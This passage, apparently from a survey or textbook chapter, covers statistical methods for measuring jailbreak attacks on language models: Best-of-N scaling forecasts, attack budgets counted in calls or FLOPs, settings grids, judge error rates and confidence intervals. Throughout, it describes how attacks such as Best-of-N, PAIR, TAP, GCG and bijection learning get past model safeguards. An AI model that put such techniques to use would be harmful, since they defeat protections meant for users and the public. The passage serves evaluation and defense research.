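Testing thousands of attempts per request is expensive, so researchers try to predict success rates at large budgets from those at small ones. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) studied an attack that repeats a request with small random alterations until one version works. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000, compared with 0.6% for asking once without alterations.

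They found that most of their curves roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ,

where N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each case. With natural logarithms, a = 3 and b = 0.3, for example, the formula gives 5% at one attempt, 47% at 100 and 83% at 10,000.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the attack success rate at up to 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average across text, image and audio attacks. They were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually did best.

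Their formula describes the curve without explaining it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar formula from unequal difficulty. Their method, SABER, assumes that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When α is small, many requests have probabilities close to zero. For large N, this gives

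ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α,

where n is the number of attempts the evaluator has actually made per request. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by the same factor. If an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, that factor is about 0.40, so the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

The obvious alternative is to estimate p for each request from its first 100 attempts and put that estimate into the repeated-attempt formula. This can understate attack success at larger budgets, because a request with no successes gets an estimate of zero. For example, a request with p = 0.2% has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but only a 14% chance of none in 1,000.

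Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 requests, using three attacks, two target models and two judges. They used each method to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts. SABER was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the simpler method by 12.04. SABER's largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

Inverting the formula also gives an estimate of how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. In the three cases that Feng and colleagues present for a 95% success rate, SABER predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

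In their data on GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations to the text did worse than a trained attack model at one attempt but overtook it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random alterations had a success rate of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the attack model.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In tests with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, the exponent kept rising as the number of attempts grew. At the rate measured at the start of the curve, ten times as many attempts would reduce the share of unbroken requests by about a fifth. At the rate measured between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the same increase would cut that share by a factor of more than 100. A rising exponent might also explain why Hughes and colleagues' predictions were too low for the most vulnerable models.

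Biroli proposes a distribution of difficulty with fewer extremely resistant requests than SABER assumes. On two small open models, its predictions of the share of requests left unbroken were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for SABER.

These results are compatible with SABER's small errors in percentage points. If a method predicts 98% success and the true rate is 99%, its error is only one percentage point, but it predicts that 2% of requests remain unbroken when the true share is 1%, which is twice as many. On the smaller of Biroli's models, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Beyond that, fewer than one request in 1,000 remained unbroken, which is less than one request in a test set of 400.

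The size of the test set also affects the end of the curve. Other researchers had reported that success there rises faster than a power law, and Biroli attributes this to small test sets. Once an attacker has broken almost all the requests, the rest of the curve depends on the hardest one. The chance that this request remains unbroken shrinks by a constant factor with every attempt, so the curve becomes exponential. When Biroli drew subsets of the requests, this change appeared later in larger subsets.

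All these predictions assume that the same attack continues under the same conditions. SABER's basic formula also predicts a success rate that approaches 100% at large budgets, because a Beta distribution gives no request a success probability of exactly zero. If half the requests are unbreakable, as in the table above, the prediction will eventually be too high.

### Attempts that are not independent

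A hundred attempts may amount to far fewer if they are copies of one another. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own experiment, where one attack sent identical text every time to a model whose temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. The attack's 100 attempts were essentially one, so they raised the temperature and ran everything again. They now recommend checking how many of the answers are different, although a defense that blocks requests with a standard refusal will also produce identical answers.

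Attempts can also be more effective than the formula suggests if the attacker learns from failures. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) provide a budget curve from OpenAI, which trains an automated attacker to test its own models. They had a language model try to make a GPT-5-series model break its higher-priority instructions, either in N independent attempts or in N sequential attempts where it could study each result before trying again.

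In both versions, success rose with the number of attempts. The sequential attacker did better with the same number of attempts, and the gap grew as that number increased. A forecast that assumes independent attempts would therefore underestimate how often an adaptive attacker succeeds.

Wallace and colleagues also compared GPT-Red, their trained attacker, with GPT-5.5 in another set of scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded more often, but it also tended to query the target more, which by itself would raise its success rate. GPT-Red still succeeded more often when they compared the two at equal numbers of queries.

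### Counting calls to the target

Papers on jailbreaks often run each method with its own budget. In the main comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, one method could collect up to 25 answers per request and another only one. On one model, the first method led by 32 percentage points. When both could collect at most five answers, it trailed by 50 points. The five-answer limit also reduced the first method from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

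*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks a shared limit of 100 target calls per request. A target call is one answer from the model under attack, including a refusal. Some attacks also use a second language model, the attacker model, to write or revise prompts. The paper counts calls to that model separately.

TAP, an attack that uses an attacker model to search through many prompts, had a success rate of 60.5% on Llama 3.1 8B after five target calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. The next table shows average success rates over five target models on a different set of 100 requests.

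| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM, which uses an attacker model to reword and disguise requests, has the highest success rate at every budget. The order of the other four attacks changes several times as the budget grows. TAP is second at ten calls and fourth at 100. PAIR, which repeatedly revises one prompt, is third at five calls and last at 100.

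The averages also hide large differences between target models. On He and colleagues' larger set of 200 requests, with 100 calls, Best-of-N had a success rate of 71.0% against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 22.5% for TAP. Against GPT-4o, TAP did better, with 85.0% to Best-of-N's 54.5%. A company that wants to know which attack threatens its model would need the curve for that model.

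He and colleagues redrew the curves after repeatedly resampling the requests for two of the models. The curves kept their overall shapes, but some of the methods' uncertainty ranges overlapped. They warn against reading much into small gaps at a single budget.

They give three reasons for measuring the attacker's budget in target calls. Every black-box attack has to call the target, but only some use an attacker model. Providers limit the number of calls and may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests. Anyone running an attack can also count its calls exactly, even when the target is a closed model whose size is secret.

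However, the number of target calls leaves out other parts of the attacker's budget. A set of eight prewritten templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of the 200 requests within eight calls, while TAP succeeded on 70.3% within 100. The templates look extremely efficient because the count excludes the work of writing them. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the count also ignores prompt length and the price of each call.

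The choice of maximum budget still matters. He and colleagues also introduce an attack and compare it with others at up to 20 target calls. Their attack averages 70.3% success on three closed models, compared with 7.0% for Best-of-N. Because Best-of-N improves steadily with more attempts, the comparison does not show how large the gap would be at 100 calls.

### Counting computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that a limit on queries ignores differences in computation between attacks, since a step of one attack can require far more computation than a step of another. They borrow the work factor from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the effort needed to break it. They measure this effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic calculations. A FLOP count does not depend on the attacker's hardware, and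 it can be converted into electricity or money for a particular machine.

They estimate the computation for one pass through a language model as

FLOPs ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of text that the model processes. An 8-billion-parameter model that handles 250 tokens needs about 4 trillion FLOPs, or 4 TFLOPs. A pass that calculates gradients costs about twice as much.

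To draw a risk-compute curve, Ehghaghi and colleagues run an attack with up to ten queries per request and record when it first succeeds. For each smaller query limit, they plot the share of requests broken within that limit against the average computation per request up to that point. They summarize the curve by the compute to 50% risk, which is the average computation at the first limit where the attack has broken at least half the requests. If the attack never breaks half, the value is infinite.

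The tests covered ten models and three attacks. JailBroken applies ready-made templates, PAIR uses an attacker model, and GCG uses the target's gradients and evaluates many candidate prompts at each step. The results for Tulu3-DPO, an open 8-billion-parameter model, show that the choice of measure can change how the attacks rank.

| Attack | Success within 10 queries | Compute to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
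| PAIR | 75% | 79.9 TFLOPs |
| JailBroken | 67% | 40.9 TFLOPs |
| GCG | 52% | 521.2 TFLOPs |

PAIR is the strongest attack if the attacker has ten queries, but JailBroken reaches 50% success with about half the computation PAIR needs. Part of the difference comes from the attacker model, which PAIR has to run at every step. The two columns also come from different points on the curves, so the switch from queries to computation may not explain the whole reversal.

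The most robust Tulu 3 model was the one trained only to imitate good answers. Two later stages of training, first on preferences between answers and then on tasks with checkable solutions, each made the model easier to attack. JailBroken's success rate within ten queries rose from 50% to 67% and then 90%, and the compute it needed to reach 50% risk fell from 52.4 to 40.9 and then 25.7 TFLOPs. Ordinary success rates alone would have led to the same conclusion here.

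The curve was more useful for comparing Qwen3-4B with a version that had additional safety training. Under PAIR, the original model was more robust when the attacker used little computation, and the safety-trained model was more robust when the attacker used more. Under GCG, the safety-trained model was less robust at every amount of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because its training used harmful requests in natural language, whereas GCG produces unusual strings of text.

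Their results on model size are harder to interpret. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% success on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on one with half a billion parameters. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation. Most of the apparent gain in robustness would therefore exist even if the attack needed the same number of steps on both models. GCG's success within ten queries fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one, which is more direct evidence that the larger model was harder to break.

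Ehghaghi and colleagues also count the judge's computation toward an attack's total. By their averages, the judge reads around 2,000 tokens at each step, while the target writes between 180 and 320. If the two models are the same size, the judge accounts for most of a template attack's computation under their formula. A real attacker could read the answers personally or use a smaller judge.

### Choosing a unit

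The number of attempts is the natural unit for forecasting because the repeated-attempt formula and SABER both use it. It works less well for comparing different kinds of attack, since an attempt may be a single message in one method and a long search in another.

Measurements by He and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B show that the better of two attacks can depend on whether the budget counts calls to the target or calls to the attacker model. To succeed on 60% of 100 requests, ReNeLLM needed a limit of one target call per request, and PAIR needed a limit of 13. But ReNeLLM made an average of 17.5 calls to its attacker model, while PAIR made 7.1. ReNeLLM is therefore better for an attacker who fears detection, and PAIR is better for one whose main expense is the attacker model.

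For a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, the number of calls to the model is probably the most useful measure of an attacker's budget, because the company can see and limit those calls. Attackers who can download the model can call their own copy as often as they like without anyone noticing, so computation is a better measure of their budget. Neither measure predicts what happens if someone shares a successful prompt, since the next person can use it in a single call.

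## What does a grid of jailbreak settings show that the best setting hides?

Most jailbreak methods have settings, such as how many times an attacker model may revise a prompt, and papers often report the attack success rate (ASR) for only one combination. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (May 2026), Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that papers should report results for the whole grid of settings. They propose one measure of how far the best setting's ASR is from the average and another of how many requests at least one setting breaks.

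### Two measures for a grid

The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best setting with the mean:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

The VSM is 0 if every setting does equally well and close to 1 if only one setting in a large grid works. For example, an attack with a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 has a mean of 16%, while an attack with a best ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2 has a mean of 40%. An attacker would prefer the first attack if they know the best settings and the second if they have to guess. The VSM depends on which settings the researchers include, since useless ones lower the mean and so raise the VSM.

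Union Coverage is the share of requests that at least one setting breaks. It pools jailbreak settings just as the pooled worst case pools attacks on an image classifier. Readers cannot work it out from a table of success rates, because two settings that each break half the requests might together break anywhere from half to all of them. Papers that already publish results for several settings would also need to report which requests each setting broke. Maple and colleagues point out that this takes no extra runs, because the researchers already have the answers.

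### Results for two attacks

Maple and colleagues tested two attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They ran the first attack, PAIR, in nine settings on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B. Each setting combined one of three templates for instructing the attacker model with one, two or three rounds of revision.

The second attack, bijection learning, teaches the target a letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. Combining six degrees of encoding with six example counts gives 36 settings. The same two models and Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once in each setting. The HarmBench classifier, a language model trained to recognize harmful answers, judged the answers for both attacks.

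| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, the best bijection setting succeeded about five times as often as the average setting, but it failed on 19 requests where other settings succeeded. The difference matters even more for Llama-3.1-8B, where a developer who saw only the best setting's attack success rate of 17% would not know that the 36 settings together succeeded on 43% of the requests.

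The full grids also show which settings produced the successes. On Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 bijection settings produced none. Six settings produced 394 of the 574 successes on Mistral-7B, 237 of 255 on Qwen3-0.6B, and 62 of 97 on Llama-3.1-8B. According to the paper's description, these six leave all 26 letters unchanged, so the request is not encoded. They include the best setting on every model.

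The code therefore seems to have contributed little to the attack on these models, which may be too small to follow it. Someone who saw only "bijection learning, 81%" would probably conclude that the code contributed a lot. An evaluator would have to send the same requests without the examples to find out whether the examples helped.

### Different settings or more attempts?

Maple and colleagues conclude that the settings complement one another because different settings break different requests. But a union over 36 settings uses 36 answers per request, while the best setting uses only one. When a model's answers vary at random, repeating a single setting also breaks more requests, as the repeated-attempt formula shows. They did not run the matching control of 36 attempts per request at the best setting.

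Without that control, the reported union of 43% doesn't show whether varying the settings was better or worse than repeating the best one. On Llama-3.1-8B, 36 attempts at the best setting would break 17% of the requests if each request always had the same outcome, but more than 99% if every request had a 17% chance of breaking on each attempt.

The published success rates allow a weaker check. With three rounds on Mistral-7B, the three PAIR templates failed on 47%, 45% and 31% of the requests. If all requests were equally difficult and success with one template were unrelated to success with another, all three would fail on 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 = 6.6% of requests, and at least one would succeed on the other 93%. That share would be higher if the templates tended to break different requests.

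| Attack and target | Union if settings were unrelated | Reported union |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 93% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 96% | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 96% | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 43% |

None of the reported unions is higher than expected, and most are lower. The most likely explanation is that some requests are hard to break in almost any setting. Some settings may still work especially well on certain requests, but the totals wouldn't show this because the requests also differ in difficulty.

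The PAIR results also allow a comparison at roughly equal numbers of attempts, since the attacker gets three answers from the target either by running three templates for one round each or by running one template for three rounds. On Mistral-7B, the three templates together succeeded on 48% of requests, while single templates succeeded on 53% to 69%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the three templates together succeeded on 66%, and single templates on 61% to 75%. Varying the template was therefore less effective than continuing with one template on Mistral-7B, and about as effective on Qwen3-0.6B.

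Chouldechova and colleagues ran a control close to the missing one, but for a different attack. That attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which determine how randomly the model chooses each word. Its inventors had sampled answers under 49 settings and reported that some settings made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues instead drew 49 answers per request under each setting, using two Llama 2 models and 100 requests.

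Under nearly every setting except the highest temperatures, about 20% of single answers succeeded, but the share of requests broken at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave others a small chance where they had almost none. That small chance hardly changes the result of a single attempt, but it makes at least one success in 49 much more likely. The attack's gains therefore came from repeated sampling at high randomness and didn't require a special combination of settings.

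They also sent each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 attempts, had reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, a new jailbreak that needs 50 attempts should have to beat sending the plain request 50 times.

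A developer can still use Union Coverage to measure how exposed a model is. If 36 attempts produce a harmful answer to every request, the model is unsafe against anyone who can make 36 attempts, whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. Limiting the number of attempts would help against repetition, whereas blocking the best template would help only if other templates and plain requests worked much less well.

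### Which results can be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability and give two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the probabilities to be answers to the same question. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The second, measurement validity, requires the test to measure those probabilities.

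Their example of a coherence failure comes from the original paper on Generation Exploitation, which reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for the gradient-based attack GCG. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers drew eight answers under each of 49 decoding settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. For GCG, they drew one answer. If every answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the prompts it produces on the way to its final one.

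By this standard, any two bijection settings in Maple and colleagues' grid are comparable, because each gives the attacker one answer per request. Two PAIR templates are comparable if they have the same number of rounds. Comparing one round with three shows the value of more rounds, but doesn't show which template is better.

The best ASR is the share of requests on which one setting, chosen after seeing the results, succeeds, while Union Coverage is the share on which the attacker succeeds when allowed a different setting for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers have used the name "Top-1" for both. Both figures generally rise with the number of settings, so the 100% for bijection learning and the 88% for PAIR on Mistral-7B do not show which attack is stronger.

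One of their examples of a measurement validity problem is the choice of requests. An earlier study reported an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ten requests that supposedly violated OpenAI's policy on political activities. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared the requests with the policy, they found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, might violate it in seven, and clearly would not in two. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something, such as help build a lobbying tool, without asking it to do so. A high success rate on these requests is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

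### How judge errors add up

Judges do make mistakes, and these can distort a comparison even when the judge is equally accurate on both models. For one answer per request, the measured ASR is on average

TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR).

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it correctly marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge reports an ASR of 46% for the first model, where its TPR is 76% and its FPR is 16%, and 60% for the second, where the rates are 90% and 30%.

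A judge's false positives also add up when an evaluator pools settings. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently across 36 settings, it would mark about 30% of requests as broken even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Missed successes matter less because the judge may recognize a success on the same request in another setting. The union over many settings, meaning the share of requests marked as broken in at least one, therefore tends to be too high.

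Researchers have found false positive rates much higher than 1%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared the HarmBench classifier, the judge that Maple and colleagues used, with human labels on 596 answers. The classifier recognized 97.4% of the harmful answers, but only 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. These figures and its overall accuracy of 90.1% imply a false positive rate of about 16%.

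At that rate, independent errors would mark practically every request as broken within 36 attempts. The bijection grids show that the errors cannot have been so frequent or so random. For each of Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier flagged none of the 2,400 answers from the 24 settings with no successes. Even a 1% rate of random errors would have produced about 24 false positives on each model.

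The classifier probably handles refusals and nonsense well and makes most of its false positives on answers that look relevant, so the risk of false positives in these grids is concentrated in the settings that produced such answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the entire union of 43% comes from 97 flagged answers, few enough for someone to read them all and count how many are really harmful.

Better judges reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers, one of 400 and one of 330. The best was JADES, which divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. Its false positive rates were 5.8% and 3.9%. The comparison may favor JADES somewhat, because its developers also created the larger set. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. One was right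 about only 64.7% of the answers it flagged in the smaller set, which contained no outright refusals.

A judge that is strict enough to avoid false positives can also miss more real successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests recent commercial models, combines three automated evaluators. On 600 human-labeled answers, they had a false positive rate of 2.3% but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. This trade-off is reasonable for a union over many settings, but it would understate the success rate of a single-attempt attack.

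*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a bleaker assessment of automated judges, based on human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models. In samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. But people labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded refusals, which judges usually classify correctly. Accuracy across all answers is therefore likely to be much higher.

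Those answers, however, determine a union. In one comparison on a small model, Best-of-N had the highest ASR at first, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged answers that were really harmful. This correction is rough, because a request with several flagged answers is more likely to be truly broken than a request with one. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

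### Eight attacks under three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Oldenburg and Chalmers University of Technology published a grid that varied the judge as well as the attack. They ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests. One judge searched for refusal phrases, another was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model with written scoring instructions. The table shows average success rates over the three models for five of the attacks.

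| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenarios (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. The judges differ in more than strictness, because the classifier scored translation much higher than the language model did but scored fictional scenarios at zero. The judge that searches for refusal phrases is the least credible of the three. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), a rule-based judge agreed with human labels only 56.0% of the time, compared with over 90% for two large language models.

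The translation attack is also a small grid, since it tries each request in four languages. The first judge counted an attempt as a success if any of the four answers lacked a refusal phrase, so it had four chances to misclassify a request translated back into English as a success.

The language model's scores may also be biased, because the same model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack and judged the results. This overlap may have helped persuasion rank first under that judge. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, and they had not checked the judge against independent human labels.

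The judges also gave different results for the plain requests that Nguyen and colleagues sent 100 times each to Llama 2. The language-model judge counted a success for 50% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and the search for refusal phrases for 100%. Nguyen and colleagues estimated 42% from an informal reading of the answers, so the language-model judge came closest to the human estimate.

When Nguyen and colleagues limited both attacks to five answers, rewriting fell from 64% to 16% and fictional scenarios rose from 32% to 66%, reversing their order. They ran each version once, so some of the change could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a swing of 82 percentage points in the gap between the two attacks.

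Some influential settings rarely appear in a grid. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with small differences in implementation, such as numerical precision and the formatting around the prompt. GCG's ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system message, which gives the model general instructions, and was 47% without one. They also compared two common judges on 5.3 million answers and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks.

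An attack or defense can change a judge's error rate by changing how the answers are written. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes in style alone could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers check the judge by hand on about 100 answers for every new attack or defense, especially for attacks that make many attempts.

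## How precise is robust accuracy measured on a small set of examples?

An evaluator who measures robust accuracy on 100 images would probably get a different figure from another 100. Using more images reduces this sampling error but not the error from a weak attack, which will miss harmful changes at about the same rate on 10,000 images as on 100. For example, extra restarts of Square Attack cut one model's score from 18.50% to 7.40%. The first figure was therefore at least 11 points too high, although its sampling error with 10,000 images would be less than one point.

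### The margin for a single figure

Suppose that a model withstands a given attack on a share p of all the images it might meet. A randomly drawn image then counts as correct with probability p, and the accuracy on n such images has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard deviations of p, so

95% half-width = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The evaluator doesn't know the true accuracy p, so they use the measured accuracy instead. The confidence interval's half-width is largest when the accuracy is 50%, and halving it takes four times as many images.

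| Number of examples | Half-width at 50% accuracy | Half-width at 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 points | 8.3 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 512 | 4.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |

In the small AutoAttack run described earlier, the model classified 26 of 50 images correctly. The interval for its robust accuracy is 52% ± 13.8 points, or roughly 38% to 66%, which includes the leaderboard's 59.53% for the same model.

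The 10,000 images in the last row are the whole CIFAR-10 test set, so the model's score on that set has no sampling error once all of them have been attacked. The margin of one point applies when that score is used to estimate how the model would do on new photographs of the same kind.

This formula works badly when the accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, or when there are few examples. If a model gets 2 of 50 images right, it gives 4% ± 5.4 points, and the lower end is below zero. If the model gets none right, the half-width is zero, as if 50 images had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids both problems by asking which values of p would make the observed result unsurprising. With a measured accuracy of a and z = 1.96, it runs from

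[a + z²/2n − z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. For 2 of 50 it gives 1.1% to 13.5%, and for 0 of 50 it gives 0% to 7.1%. The two methods nearly agree for middling accuracies on several hundred images, so an evaluator can simply use Wilson throughout.

### A margin for the whole curve

A reader of a security curve looks at many values of ε, and a separate 95% interval at each one would miss somewhere on the curve more than 5% of the time. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that covers all of them at once. It applies because the curve shows the share of images whose smallest harmful change is larger than ε, which is one minus the empirical distribution function of those distances. The probability that the sample's curve is more than t away from the curve for all images, at any ε, is at most 2 × exp(−2nt²).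 Setting this to 5% gives

t = √(ln 40 / 2n) ≈ 1.36/√n.

The band is therefore 13.6 points either way for 100 images, 4.3 for 1,000 and 1.4 for 10,000. That is about 40% wider than the interval for a single point at 50% accuracy, a modest increase for a band that holds at every point on the curve. The band has the same width everywhere, so it is wider than necessary where the curve is close to 0% or 100%.

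The band surrounds the curve that this attack would produce on all images, and the true curve may lie well below that one. Only the upper edge of the band bounds true robustness, however many images are tested. A one-sided version of the inequality, with 1.22 in place of 1.36, shows with 95% confidence that true robust accuracy is at most 3.9 points above a curve measured on 1,000 images, at every ε.

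The area under the curve, which equals the mean distance, also has a margin of error. If all the distances lie between 0 and R, their standard deviation is at most R/2, so with 1,000 images the margin is at most 3.1% of R.

### Comparing two models on the same images

Papers usually test competing defenses on the same images, which allows a more sensitive comparison than two separate intervals. Suppose model A is right on 600 of 1,000 attacked images and model B on 570. If each model had been tested on its own 1,000 images, the difference would be 3 ± 4.3 percentage points, and B might well be the better model. With shared images, the margin of error depends on how often only one of the models is right.

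| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 540 | 385 |
| Only A correct | 60 | 215 |
| Only B correct | 30 | 185 |
| Neither correct | 370 | 215 |

McNemar's test ignores the images on which both models succeed or both fail, since these cannot show which model is better. If the models were equally robust, each disagreement would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. With b disagreements in favor of A and c in favor of B, the test statistic is

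z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. In the first case z is 30/√90 = 3.2, with a p-value of about 0.002. In the second it is 30/√400 = 1.5, with a p-value of about 0.13. The accuracies are identical in both cases, so a reader who has only the percentages cannot run the test. (With fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact coin-toss calculation is safer than z.)

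Some published gaps are too small for any test to confirm. In the 2026 evaluation by Scionis and colleagues, two models have robust accuracies of 67.9% and 67.8% on 1,000 images, a difference of one image. The robust accuracies of the seven CIFAR-10 models ranked 8th to 14th under ℓ2 span 4.5 points. This is slightly more than the 4.2-point margin for an unpaired comparison, so the 8th and 14th models can be told apart, but neighboring models differ by less than a point on average.

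Someone who compares whole curves by running McNemar's test at ten perturbation sizes has ten chances of a false alarm. A simple but cautious remedy is to require a p-value below 0.5% at each size instead of 5%.

### The best of several noisy results

Picking the best of several results introduces a bias, because the winner's lead is usually due partly to luck. If ten defenses all have a true robust accuracy of 60% and an evaluator measures each on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the highest of the ten figures will average 62.4%. With samples of 100 images, it will average 67.5%. Testing the defenses on the same images reduces the bias, because their errors are partly correlated, but doesn't eliminate it. A developer who tries ten versions of one defense and reports the best faces the same bias, as does an attacker who tries many settings.

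Sampling error also affects measures that use the best setting in a grid, such as the Variant Sensitivity Measure. If nine jailbreak settings all had a true success rate of 50%, and each was tested on 100 requests with independent results, the highest observed rate would average about 57%. The measure would then be about 0.13, even though the settings were equally good.

The remedy is to choose on one set of examples and report results on another. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) did this for the consortium MLCommons in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tried different configurations of each attack on about 15 development prompts and three models, kept the configurations that succeeded most often, and left the development prompts out of the benchmark. Fifteen prompts are too few to identify the best configuration reliably, so some of the chosen attacks may be weaker than they could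 have been. But luck on the development prompts cannot inflate the final success rates.

The separation was less complete for models. One of the three models used to choose configurations, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, was also one of the eight in the benchmark, and one attack used it to write prompts. Maple and colleagues noticed this only after running the tests, and they warn that the results may overstate how much attacks weaken that model.

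### DiffPure's 512 images

Evaluators often use small samples because attacks on some defenses are slow. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes before an ordinary classifier processes the image. In the main CIFAR-10 setup, DiffPure takes 10.56 seconds per image, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. An attack has to run DiffPure many times, so the team measured robust accuracy on 512 randomly chosen test images.

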